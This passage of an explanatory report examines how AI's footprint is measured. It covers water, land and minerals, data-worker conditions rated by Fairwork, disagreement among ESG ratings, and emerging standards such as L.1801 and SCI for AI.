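Chip factories add to the total because they repeatedly rinse silicon wafers with highly purified water. Much of this water leaves as wastewater that the factories can treat and return, so they too withdraw more than they consume.

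### Why Mistral's water figure is 170 times Google's

Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water for a median Gemini prompt, and Mistral reports 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer. Google counts only the water consumed for cooling at its data centres. Mistral took a life-cycle approach, which also includes the water that power stations evaporate and that factories use to make chips.

Adding power-station water to Google's figure narrows the gap. At the US average of 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours adds 1.1 millilitres, for a total of about 1.3. Mistral's figure is then about 34 times as large, and removing the 5% of it that comes from hardware barely changes that. The difference in boundaries therefore explains a factor of about five, and something else must explain the rest.

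Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of electricity used. Mistral's 400-token answer may be longer than the response to Google's median prompt, and Large 2 is a big model that may have run on less busy servers. Nobody outside Mistral can check this because the company hasn't published its electricity use in kilowatt-hours.

Mistral's totals for Large 2, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, work out at about 14 litres per kilogram. For a single answer, the ratio is 39 litres per kilogram. This could be because Mistral answers questions on a grid with more nuclear power, like France's, since nuclear power emits little carbon but evaporates a lot of water. But at around 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly the French level, an answer emitting 1.14 grams would use about 20 watt-hours, far more than other estimates for an answer of this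 length. Knowing how much electricity Mistral used and which grid supplied it would resolve the discrepancy.

One number covers on-site water use and the other covers the full life cycle, but people who quote them side by side often treat them as a comparison of the companies' efficiency. The on-site figure is more useful to a town deciding whether to supply a data centre with water. The life-cycle figure gives a better idea of AI's total demand for water, but it counts every litre equally, even though a litre matters much more in some places than in others.

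### Land and minerals

In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked AI companies to disclose their full environmental impacts and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030 (UN University, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative*, 2026). The announcement mentions carbon, water and land footprints. AI companies rarely include land in their per-prompt figures, and neither Google nor Mistral does.

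Measuring land use raises the same boundary problem as measuring water use. The invented data centre and its car park might cover a few hectares, but a solar farm that generates 100 GWh a year would need well over 100 hectares. For a gas-fired power station, the analyst has to decide whether to include the wells and pipelines. A wind farm covers a wide area, but farmers can use most of the land between the turbines, so the analyst could count the whole site or only the foundations and roads. Moving from gas to solar power, as Guterres recommends, would cut a provider's carbon and water figures but increase the land it reports. Hectares also don't show how the land was used before. Panels on a warehouse roof or an old quarry do less damage than panels in a cleared forest.

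Mineral depletion is usually measured in antimony equivalent, the unit used in Mistral's assessment. The result depends on whether the analyst counts all the minerals in the Earth's crust or only the deposits that companies can mine at a profit. Neither method measures the damage done by mining itself, so a kilogram of copper has the same score whether it comes from a well-run mine or one that poisons a river.

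A provider can measure its electricity use every second, but it relies on the manufacturer and its suppliers to disclose how much gold, copper or tantalum is in a server.

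## Social effects, and the ESG scores that try to cover them

A manufacturer that wants to disclose how much copper is in a server can weigh it. AI's effects on people are harder to measure. Figures exist for some of them, but each leaves out something important:

| Effect | A figure somebody could collect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Hourly pay | Unpaid waiting time, distressing material, fear of dismissal |
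| Harm and bias to users | Error rate for each group of users | What a mistake costs the person |
| Privacy | Number of people whose data leaked | How sensitive the data were |
| Jobs | Posts cut or created | What would have happened without AI |
| Noise, bills and water near data centres | Decibels, dollars, litres | Time of day, household income, local drought |

### Why there is no social equivalent of a tonne of carbon

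Analysts can add methane and carbon dioxide emissions together because both gases warm the planet and climate science provides a conversion rate, with a tonne of methane counting as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years. No such rate exists between an unpaid hour of labelling and a leaked medical record. Carbon dioxide also has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, so a tonne saved in one country makes up for a tonne emitted in another, whereas a pay rise in Manila doesn't help a content moderator in Nairobi who has nightmares.

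The same system can also have different effects in different places. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, points out that most datasets for medical AI come from a few rich settings, mainly the United States and China. Diagnostic tools trained on them work less well in African, South Asian or Latin American healthcare. The same model could be accurate in a Boston hospital and much less accurate in a hospital in Dar es Salaam, so a single bias score would be wrong for at least one of them.

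The effect of a data centre's noise also depends on where the centre is. Fans that nobody notices beside a motorway can keep people awake in a quiet village. Some disputes are about rights rather than quantities. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) mentions an Indigenous group in Brazil that took TikTok to court over a planned data centre. Measuring water use and noise wouldn't settle what rights the group has over the project.

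The main difficulty in measuring AI's effect on jobs is setting the baseline, which is the number of jobs there would have been without AI. Electricity use can be metered without such an estimate. Suppose a call centre introduces a chatbot, and its staff falls from 100 to 80 in a year when the number of calls drops by 10%. An analyst could attribute all 20 lost jobs to AI, or only 10 if staffing would have fallen in line with calls. If the company had been about to move the work abroad anyway, the number might be zero.

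Much of the work is also hidden in subcontracts. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that AI's supply chains follow the outsourcing and offshoring patterns of older global industries. A provider may buy a labelled dataset from a company that hires another company to find the workers, and the invoice need not list the workers' hours. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) drew on workers' accounts of their conditions to give an overview of the organisations behind outsourced data work on the continent. Its authors knew of no earlier overview that did so.

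Some workers have obtained the records themselves. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes how moderators demanded employment documents under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to see the data a company holds on them. The moderators could use the law from Africa because their employers transferred personal data to Europe. The study draws on four cases, too few to estimate how common any problem is. But the companies can't easily dispute documents they supplied, and the workers didn't need their employers to agree to an audit.

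### Counting hours and weighting them by risk

Social life cycle assessment is meant to assess effects on people, as ordinary LCA assesses effects on the environment. The UN Environment Programme published guidelines for it in 2009 and revised them in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard, ISO 14075, in 2024. The guidelines cover effects on workers, local communities, consumers, children, other companies in the supply chain and society as a whole.

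A common version of the method measures risk in worker-hours:

1. The analyst chooses a functional unit and a boundary, as in any LCA.
2. For each stage inside the boundary, the analyst estimates how many hours people worked.
3. A database gives a risk level for each country and industry, separately for topics such as low pay, child labour and accidents.
4. The analyst multiplies the hours by a factor for the risk level and adds up the results, usually in "medium-risk hours".

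The factors are conventions, and the two best-known databases use different ones. In PSILCA, an hour at very high risk counts as 100 medium-risk hours. In the Social Hotspots Database, it counts as 10. In both, an hour at low risk counts as a tenth of a medium-risk hour. For an invented model, the results for low pay might look like this:

| Work | Hours | Risk of low pay | Medium-risk hours, PSILCA factors | Medium-risk hours, Social Hotspots factors |
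|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | 100,000 | Very high | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Assembling servers | 30,000 | Medium | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Engineering | 200,000 | Low | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 330,000 | | 10,050,000 | 1,050,000 |

The totals differ almost tenfold for the same people doing the same work. Labelling would rank as the main problem in both databases, though, and the method is most useful for this kind of screening. A provider with hundreds of suppliers could use it to decide where to send an inspector first.

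The social footprint per token has serious weaknesses as a measure of performance. Like training emissions per token, it shrinks as the model serves more tokens, even though the labellers earn no more than before. The risk levels are averages for a country and industry, so a supplier that pays well gets the same result as its worst local competitor.

Cutting pay can even lower the estimated social footprint. Analysts seldom know how many hours people worked, so they often estimate the hours from what the buyer spent, using the industry's typical labour costs and wages. If a provider forces its labelling supplier to cut the price by 20%, the estimated hours and the social footprint also fall by 20%, even if the supplier takes the whole cut out of wages. To correct this, analysts need to find out what happens at that particular supplier.

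### Scoring the employers

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores individual employers out of ten on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. For pay, the first point requires at least the local minimum wage for all hours worked, paid on time and in full. The second requires a living wage, enough for a basic but decent standard of living.

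Researchers study company documents, meet managers and interview workers. External reviewers score the evidence independently, and the company can submit more before the score becomes final. A missing point means only that the researchers couldn't confirm that the company met the standard.

Fairwork (2025) assessed Sama, a data annotation company with over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, whose clients have included Meta and Microsoft. Fairwork (2025) separately assessed a site in the Philippines where Appen, which has worked for Amazon and Nvidia, employed about 1,400 data workers.

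| Principle | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Appen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Appen has the higher total in 2025, but the only point both companies earned is for paying the minimum wage. A client mainly worried about workers' safety would prefer Sama, and one worried about bullying would prefer Appen.

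Sama's fall from 5 to 3 is also hard to interpret. The company started with no points in 2023 and reached 5 after providing more evidence and committing to 24 changes. In 2025, Fairwork gave points only for policies and practices already in place, and it couldn't confirm that Sama had made seven of the 24 changes. Fairwork found that some conditions had improved since 2023, so part of the drop reflects stricter scoring.

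Sama's workers said they sometimes had to correct tasks, attend meetings or go to wellness sessions outside paid hours. Some had been "benched" between contracts, waiting unpaid for a renewal that might not come. Sama's policy protects the right to join a union, but one worker said freedom of speech was "there on paper but not in practice". At Appen, one in five workers surveyed struggled to meet targets and got a reprimand for missing them. Content moderators there can blur disturbing images, but managers acknowledged that workers have to remove the blur when they can't judge an image with it on.

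#### Who has to live on a living wage?

Neither company got the point for a living wage, and both disputes were about how to calculate one. Sama says it uses the Anker methodology, an established approach, but Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left dependants out of the food costs, although food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238), which is still below independent living wage estimates that include dependants.

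Appen pays $278 a month. It argued that the living wage published by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, was meant to support a whole family, which might have several earners. The foundation told Fairwork to apply the figure to each worker, because nobody can know how many people in a household work. Both positions are defensible, since a couple who each earn half the living wage can support their family, but a single parent on that salary can't. Of the workers who answered Appen's survey, 57% worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs.

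Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) of Tinkogroup shows how far apart the minimum wage and a living wage can be. Tinkogroup is an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, who mostly live in Ukraine. The contractors earn about $387 a month on average, roughly twice the Ukrainian minimum wage but less than local estimates of a living wage. They have no paid leave, and new recruits work for two months on a verbal agreement. Their pay in dollars is well above Appen's, but neither company could show that it paid a living wage.

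#### How good is the evidence?

Sama didn't let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its workers, so they found 32 people to interview through unions, worker organisations, academic contacts and social media. Workers with complaints may be more likely to come forward, so the interviews can show that a problem exists but not how many people it affects. Appen allowed a visit and a survey, and 129 people responded, about 9% of the workforce. Fairwork doesn't try to build representative samples, so a one-point difference between Sama and Appen means little.

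Companies can also earn points for changes on paper. When the researchers raised the problem of unpaid overtime, Sama rewrote its policy to count the disputed activities as working time, and Fairwork accepted this as sufficient for the minimum-wage point. Only a later visit could establish whether workers are now paid for that time. But Fairwork is also trying to get companies to rewrite their policies, so its assessments can change what they measure, whereas measuring a data centre's electricity use doesn't reduce it. Sama made or promised 22 changes during the 2025 assessment, and Appen and Tinkogroup made 15 each. Tinkogroup's changes included a right to refuse distressing tasks.

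The scores still cover few suppliers. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) rates another 16 online work platforms, some of which offer data annotation, and Fairwork (2025) has assessed Humans in the Loop, which uses subcontractors in places affected by conflict. These scores all rate suppliers, but a provider could report on its own supply chain by publishing the share of its data-work spending that goes to suppliers with, say, at least five points. Unassessed suppliers would lower that share, giving the provider a reason to have them assessed. Fairwork has started a certification scheme that encourages large buyers such as AI providers to write its standards into their contracts.

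### Two firms and one number

Many investors want a single score that covers workers, energy and everything else. Suppose AI firm A scores 80 out of 100 on energy and 30 on labour, while firm B scores 50 and 70. An investor who cares most about the climate might give energy a weight of 70% and labour 30%, while one who cares most about workers might do the reverse:

| Weights | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
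| Energy 70%, labour 30% | 65 | 56 |
| Energy 30%, labour 70% | 45 | 64 |

Firm A leads whenever energy's weight is above about 57%, and firm B leads below that. Nothing about either company has changed.

The ranking can also change when the weights stay the same. Suppose the first rater gave firm A 80 because it uses little energy per token. A second rater measures total electricity use, which is growing fast, and gives it 60. With the 70/30 weights, firm A now scores 51 and firm B ranks higher with 56. A third rater doesn't cover labour, so firm A ranks higher by 80 to 50.

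#### Where real ratings disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) measured how much each kind of disagreement matters among real ESG ratings. They used 2014 ratings of 924 companies from six agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics, and all 709 indicators behind them. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which all estimate how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of about 0.99. The agencies agreed less on social matters (0.42) than on the environment (0.53), and least on governance (0.30).

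To find the causes, the researchers sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water or labour practices. They then estimated the weight each agency gave to each category, and these weights reproduced the agencies' overall ratings closely. For each pair of agencies, this let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The agencies assess the same category differently | 56% |
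| Scope | One agency covers a category that the other leaves out | 38% |
| Weight | The agencies give the same category different importance | 6% |

Differences in how agencies measured the same attribute caused more than half of the disagreement between their ESG scores. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases that workers bring. Differences in how agencies weighted the attributes caused hardly any of the disagreement, although most arguments about ESG scores are about weights. The agencies disagreed even about public facts, such as whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board, where the average correlation between their ratings was only 0.59. On indigenous rights, two agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions.

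Some of the errors seem to spread from one category to another. A company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with that agency in others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Agencies may have one analyst assess a whole company, so that the analyst's general impression affects every score. Some also give a low mark whenever a company leaves a question blank, however well it performs. Because of the rater effect, an AI company known for buying clean power could get a higher score for labour than it deserves.

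The exact split between scope, measurement and weights depends on the method. When Berg and colleagues used a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement. The result also depends on the categories, some of which are very broad. "Supply chain" contains 21 indicators from Sustainalytics and three from S&P Global, and the study counts any difference between the two sets as a difference in measurement. If only identical indicators counted as the same category, all the disagreement would be about scope. But weights remained a minor cause under the alternative technique, and measurement was still the largest cause in data from 2017. Measurement's share rose to 60% when the researchers used the categories of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which has its own social metrics for investors.

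The sample isn't limited to AI companies, but ratings of AI companies seem unlikely to be more consistent. Agencies that disagree about who chairs a board will have more trouble agreeing on working conditions several subcontractors down the supply chain. An industry-wide agreement on how much weight to give labour would leave most of the disagreement in place. Agreeing on what counts as paid time, or whether a living wage must cover a worker's children, would help more.

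In a later article of the same name, Berg (2025) argues that the divergence will persist because ESG, unlike credit, has no single outcome to measure. He favours standardising what companies disclose but warns that regulating how agencies interpret it could hinder innovation. Better disclosure would reduce the measurement problem but wouldn't remove the rater effect, since two analysts can form different impressions of the same report.

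### ESG schemes built for AI

General ESG ratings have no obvious category for harms such as bias in models or trauma among data labellers, so researchers have designed schemes specifically for AI. Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed a framework in 2021 and developed it into the AI ESG protocol in 2023. Under the protocol, a company examines its AI capabilities, its AI assets (such as data and models) and the activities it uses them for. It then describes the good and bad effects, using the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a checklist.

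The company has to consider the social effects of its AI at three levels. A bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, would look at individual applicants, at groups or districts that might lose access to credit, and at inequality in the whole economy. It would also consider how one effect leads to another. The result is a structured account rather than a score. This suits effects that have no common unit, but it makes companies hard to compare, and each company is assessing itself.

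Interest in Sætra's work appears to be academic. Le Goff cites the 2021 framework in a discussion of EU reporting rules, and Stinckwich and colleagues use both versions to argue that ESG methods can be applied to AI. There is little sign that companies report under the protocol. No law or major investor requires it, and a company that followed it properly would be voluntarily disclosing bad news about itself.

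A second scheme is for investors. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity published it in 2024 after talking to 28 companies. It has three parts:

- An overview of how AI is used in different industries helps the investor judge whether a company's use of it is important enough to investigate.
- Ten governance indicators cover matters such as whether the board is accountable for AI, whether the company has a public policy on it, and how it deals with incidents.
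- A set of more detailed questions, based on Australia's AI ethics principles, covers areas such as fairness, privacy and safety.

This scheme has a more obvious user, because Alphinity can raise the questions with the companies it invests in. Its developers reported attention and positive feedback from other investors, which is weaker evidence than a list of funds that use it. The governance indicators show whether a company has procedures, but not whether they work. A provider could have a board committee, a published policy and an incident register while its labelling supplier fails to pay workers for overtime.

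#### When there is no company to score

ESG scores rate companies, but some AI systems don't belong to a company. Stinckwich and colleagues studied AI systems as digital public goods, meaning open systems that serve development goals and meet set standards for privacy and avoiding harm. One group may train such a model, another may adapt it to a local language, and a health ministry may deploy it in clinics. If the model misdiagnoses patients, none of the three has an annual report that covers the whole system.

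The study combined a literature review with interviews and a survey of 37 people. It recommends a small set of compulsory indicators on public value and risk, and ESG-type measures that cover labour conditions across the AI supply chain as well as environmental performance. But it concludes that these measures must change before they can apply to open systems. Someone first has to decide how far along the chain an assessment should go and who is responsible for each part. Life cycle assessment can set that boundary for a product, but it doesn't assign responsibility for the results.

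### The case for one score, and against it

A fund with shares in 3,000 companies can't read 3,000 social audits, and a government department buying a chatbot may have one afternoon to compare the bids. Without a score, many investors and buyers will ignore social effects. A public score also puts pressure on the company, as Fairwork intends, because a fall from 5 to 3 is easier to fit in a headline than a list of unconfirmed commitments.

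Combining measures can also make scores more consistent between agencies. Berg and colleagues found that agencies' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the environment as a whole. Some of the disagreements cancel out when an agency adds its categories together. The overall score is useful to an investor who wants a rough ranking, but not to a town that needs to know about water.

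The main objection to a total score is that it lets a company offset harm to one group with benefits to another. In firm A's score of 65, good energy performance makes up for bad labour conditions, but the labellers get none of the benefit. A total also encourages the company to improve whatever is cheapest. If firm A can gain ten points on energy by buying certificates, its total rises by seven points under the 70/30 weights. To get the same increase from labour, it would have to raise that score by more than 23 points, probably by paying people more.

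Publishing the score for each part beside the total partly solves this problem, because readers can then apply their own weights. Requiring a minimum score on each part solves more of it. If firms must score at least 40 on both energy and labour, firm A fails whatever the weights, and it can't pass by buying certificates. Fairwork applies a similar rule within each principle. For example, a company can't earn the living-wage point without first paying the minimum wage. But Fairwork doesn't require a minimum score on every principle, so Appen could score 4 with no points for its workers' conditions or contracts.

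## What the AI-specific standards settle

The new standards for measuring AI's footprint deal with the environment, where units such as the kilogram and the kilowatt-hour already exist. None of them sets a measure for the pay or working conditions of data workers. Six documents matter most:

| Document | Publisher | Status |
|---|---|---|
| L.1801, with its twin ES 204 135 | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and ETSI | ITU version in force since February 2026 |
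| Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI | Green Software Foundation, an industry group | Ratified in late 2025 |
| TR 20226 | ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies | Technical report, July 2025 |
| TR 18145 | CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts | Technical report, February 2025 |
| prEN 18287, nicknamed "frugal AI" | CEN and CENELEC | Draft, October 2026 |
| P7100 | IEEE, an engineers' association | In development, planned for 2026 |

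A technical report only gives information, so a company can't comply with one. The two drafts can still change. A provider that wants to follow a finished method today can choose between L.1801 and SCI for AI, which are both voluntary.

### How L.1801 divides up an AI system's life

The ITU developed L.1801 jointly with ETSI and approved it after 19 months of work. ETSI's members had until 8 June 2026 to vote on the European version, but the ITU version is in force whatever they decided. The ITU's project record lists eight supporters: China Unicom, China Telecom, State Grid, ZTE, Nokia, Orange, Colombia and the French regulator ARCEP. Most are telecoms companies, and none is a leading provider of AI models.

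L.1801 adapts L.1410, the ITU's life cycle assessment (LCA) method for digital equipment, networks and services. L.1410 divides a product's life into four stages, which don't suit software very well, since nobody mines a model or takes it to a recycling plant. L.1801 therefore assigns each phase of an AI system's life to one of the four:

| LCA stage | Hardware | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Extracting and processing materials | None |
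| Production | Making chips and servers | Inception, design and development, verification and validation; includes initial training |
| Use | Installation, cooling, maintenance | Deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation; includes inference and continuous learning |
| End of life | Recycling and disposal | Retirement, such as deleting or archiving data |

The production stage includes early surveys, trial versions and the choice of algorithm as well as training. A provider that counts only the final training run hasn't covered the whole stage. The final runs of Moshi, a speech model, took under 4% of the computing, so counting only those would leave out most of it. But L.1801 has no specific rule for dividing the impact of an experiment that contributed to several models.

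Putting initial training under production also changes the meaning of "embodied emissions". L.1410 uses the term for everything outside the use stage, so it includes the electricity for initial training as well as the manufacture of the chips. A reader who thinks the term covers only hardware could mistake training emissions for manufacturing emissions. L.1801 reduces this risk by requiring a separate figure for training.

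The method also has to define when one system ends and another begins. Updates, bug fixes and retraining belong to the same life cycle as long as the system's requirements don't change. If they do, the analyst has a new system to assess, possibly with a new functional unit. For example, a customer-service bot that is updated with this year's products is still the same system, but it becomes a new one if its owner extends it to approve refunds. The rule is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because a provider whose original requirement was "a helpful assistant" could arguably treat several generations of models as one system.

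### What L.1801 requires, and what it only recommends

Climate change is the only impact that every assessment has to cover. ETSI recommends assessing others too and suggests water, land, minerals and fossil fuels, but the analyst decides which to include. A provider can therefore comply without publishing a water figure. A provider that wants to include the water used by power stations may struggle, because it would need to know which stations were running at the time.

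L.1801 uses "should" for its preference for market-based emissions figures, which makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement, for which standards use "shall". Analysts can use location-based figures when they have no market-based ones, and the world average only as a last resort. ETSI prefers market-based figures because it considers their results the most accurate. This is surprising, since companies can still match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year.

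The rules for dividing a foundation model's emissions leave even more to the analyst. L.1801 bases the shares on estimated inference volumes and the number of derived models, "where available". For other models that feed into a new one, it uses only the new model's inference volume. Analysts without their own figures can use estimates from the literature if they document them. A note suggests that they also consider a model's age and number of downloads, and adds that further guidance would help.

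Every report must state whether it complies fully or partially, and justify any exceptions. This makes L.1801 usable for companies that can't get data from their suppliers. A provider could also publish a figure for inference alone, as Google did, and describe it as partially compliant. The provider would have to explain in the report why it had left out training, but the headline would probably omit that explanation.

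Two of the reporting rules are useful. Analysts must test how much the result depends on their assumptions, which would show the effect of a guess about lifetime tokens. They should also report energy consumption separately for training and inference. Readers can apply whichever emissions factor they prefer to a figure in kilowatt-hours, which Mistral's assessment lacked.

### The SCI score

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, which is also an ISO standard, gives any piece of software a score:

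SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the energy the software uses, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the carbon intensity of the local grid. M is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and R is the functional unit. The specification has a formula for M too:

M = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

Suppose making a server emitted 1,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the server lasts four years. That is about 28 grams for each hour of its life. A chatbot that reserves a quarter of the server for an hour accounts for 7 grams. If it also uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that adds 200 grams. If it gives 1,000 answers in the hour, its score is about 0.21 grams per answer.

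Clean-power contracts, certificates and carbon offsets don't affect the score. A developer can lower it only by using less electricity or less hardware, or by running the software at a time or place with cleaner power. The foundation chose these rules because it wants the score to reward engineering. The drawback is that a provider that pays for a new wind farm gets no credit unless the local grid becomes cleaner.

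#### Separate scores for providers and consumers

The AI version has two scores, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*. The provider score covers developing, training and deploying a model, and the consumer score covers inference and monitoring. A company that uses a model can't make the model's training more efficient, so the consumer score includes only emissions the company can influence.

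The suggested units are tokens for language models, inferences for classifiers and FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) for the efficiency of training. Measuring training per FLOP avoids the need to forecast how many tokens a model will serve over its lifetime. But a provider that wastes half its training on a bad design doubles both its emissions and its FLOPs, so its score per FLOP stays the same. The parent specification also allows people to add scores only if they have the same unit. A customer with one score per FLOP and another per token would still need that lifetime token count to work out the full footprint of an answer.

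The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) proposed treating training as embodied emissions, much as L.1801 does, and said that this needed a clear method for dividing them up. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper from Amazon by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, reports that no standardised method exists. It warns that an analyst's choices can change the emissions per request by an order of magnitude.

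The 2025 report also proposed that, under any such standard, two independent teams should be able to measure the same system and get comparable figures without talking to each other. This is a good test, and the parent specification would probably fail it. Its users choose the boundary and the unit, whether to measure a real system or model one in a laboratory, and whether to use average or marginal grid emissions. On the grid described earlier, with an average of 180 grams per kilowatt-hour and a marginal factor of 450, two teams' emissions figures for electricity alone could differ by a factor of 2.5.

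The AI version should do better because it defines the two boundaries and suggests units. Four organisations have tested it in a Green Software Foundation programme, some as providers and some as consumers. Their four use cases were different, so the trial showed that companies could apply the method but not that two of them would get the same answer.

### Two technical reports and two drafts

ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (TR 20226, 2025) is a 61-page overview of what a company could measure. Its supply chain section runs from mining and smelting to the abandonment, collection, recovery or disposal of old devices. Few published footprints go that far. TR 20226 is a good checklist for drawing a system boundary, but it offers "potential metrics" rather than requirements.

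The European report, TR 18145, is half as long. According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, it is aligned with TR 20226 but focuses more on Europe's energy system, including the cables that carry power between countries. Its chapter on quantification has sections on estimating carbon footprints and comparing efficiency.

The "frugal AI" draft could have more influence, because it contains requirements. The abstract published by DIN, the German standards body, in *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems* (2026) covers evaluating, reporting and reducing the impacts of AI from inception to end of life. It addresses both companies that develop AI and companies that use it. According to an earlier abstract, in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental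 impact evaluation*, the standard was to provide "a harmonized calculation method", but the current abstract doesn't mention one. The committee may have changed only the wording, but companies need a single method to make their figures comparable.

The nickname may also raise false expectations, because the abstract doesn't include the resource limit that the French working group on frugal AI started from.

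One of the six, IEEE's P7100, is titled *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The Coalition for Sustainable AI included both P7100 and the frugal AI draft in its calendar for 2026, but warned that the dates were very uncertain.

### Where the documents conflict

| | L.1801 | SCI for AI | TR 20226 and TR 18145 | prEN 18287 and P7100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
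| Unit | Analyst's choice; examples include tokens | Tokens, inferences or FLOPs, depending on the system | None required | Open until publication |
| Boundary | Whole life cycle, or a stated part of it | Separate for provider and consumer | None required | Whole life cycle in prEN 18287; open in P7100 |
| Training | Part of production, with its own figure | In the provider score | No fixed rule | Within the life cycle in prEN 18287; open in P7100 |
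| Electricity | Market-based preferred | Local grid only | No fixed rule | Open until publication |
| Water | Optional | Not counted | Covered, but not required | Open until publication |
| Verification | Critical review in line with L.1410; statement of full or partial compliance | Publish the score, boundary and method | Nothing to verify | Open until publication |

The clearest conflict is over electricity. L.1801 prefers market-based figures, while the Green Software Foundation uses location-specific grid factors for AI too. Suppose a service generates a trillion tokens a year using 1 gigawatt-hour of electricity, and its share of hardware emissions is 40 tonnes. Its owner has bought certificates for all the electricity. On the grid with an average of 180 grams and a marginal factor of 450, the results without training are:

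| Method | Kilograms per million tokens |
|---|---|
| L.1801, market-based | 0.04 |
| SCI, average grid emissions | 0.22 |
| SCI, marginal grid emissions | 0.49 |

The highest figure is 12 times the lowest, for the same tokens from the same machines. The conflict also affects real models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 family. For its training, L.1801 would favour the market-based figure of zero, while the SCI formula would start from the location-based figure of 11,390 tonnes.

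The methods also allocate emissions from idle machines differently. Suppose two customers share 20 servers. One reserves 15 but keeps only five busy, and the other reserves five and keeps them all busy. SCI divides the hardware emissions in proportion to the servers reserved, so the first customer is assigned three-quarters of them. L.1801 divides them by usage. If the analyst measures usage in busy hours, each customer is assigned half, and the second customer's share includes emissions from the first's idle servers. SCI's rule seems fairer here, and it gives the first customer a reason to release the servers it doesn't need.

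A provider could avoid most of these conflicts by publishing its energy use and hardware emissions separately and showing the market-based and location-based results together. Both methods allow this, but a provider that wants a single low number can choose the method that produces it.

### When programmers use AI

The figures so far describe the footprint of the AI itself, which L.1801 calls first-order effects. Second-order effects are the direct changes in the user's work from using AI, and higher-order effects are the wider changes that follow, such as rebound, where efficiency makes something cheaper, so people consume more of it.

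To assess these effects, L.1801 relies on an earlier ITU method, L.1480, in which the analyst draws a "consequence tree". ETSI gives an example for programmers who use AI to write code:

- **First-order effects** include the programmers' share of the AI's life cycle, and any new computers or network capacity they need.
- **Second-order effects** include fewer or different web searches, less time spent writing code, new ways of testing it, and changes in how long the finished program takes to run. Some programmers may give up on AI and return to coding without it.
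- **Higher-order effects** include products that the company couldn't have developed before, customers who now expect AI in every project, and whatever the company does with the money it saves or loses.

The tree contains no numbers, and most of its branches mention only a "change", which could be good or bad for the climate. The following invented numbers for one company show why every branch matters:

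| Effect | Change in emissions, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Share of the AI's footprint | +10 |
| Less time spent writing code | −6 |
| More testing and correction | +2 |
| Finished programs run faster on customers' servers | −15 |
| Two extra products, each with its own servers | +30 |

An analyst who stopped after the fourth row would report a saving of 9 tonnes, but including the last row changes this to an increase of 21 tonnes. A company that sells coding tools therefore has an interest in where the tree ends. The fourth row could also be an increase, since AI may write code that runs more slowly.

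L.1801 tries to limit this freedom by requiring the analyst to identify a specific user and justify the choice of effects, including showing that they weren't cherry-picked. The baseline must be credible and up to date. If it describes the past, it must be based on observations of how that user worked before using the system. Few companies will have made such observations, and a company whose programmers have used AI for years can't make them now. L.1801 also recommends monitoring higher-order effects over time, because AI changes quickly and the effects could be large.

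L.1480 covers only greenhouse gases, but the tree for programmers has an extra branch for effects without a carbon figure. This branch includes the loss of skill in coding without AI, changes in workload, and whether junior programmers learn to work independently. L.1801 calls for analysts to identify these effects but doesn't call for measuring them.

The two technical reports emphasise different halves of the problem. TR 20226 has a section on rebound effects but explicitly excludes the ways AI could improve sustainability. TR 18145, the European report, has a chapter on the environmental benefits of AI, but its table of contents doesn't mention rebound. The introduction to the project also describes avoided emissions as "Scope 4", although the GHG Protocol has only three scopes. A company that read only TR 18145 could easily form too favourable a view of AI's environmental impact.

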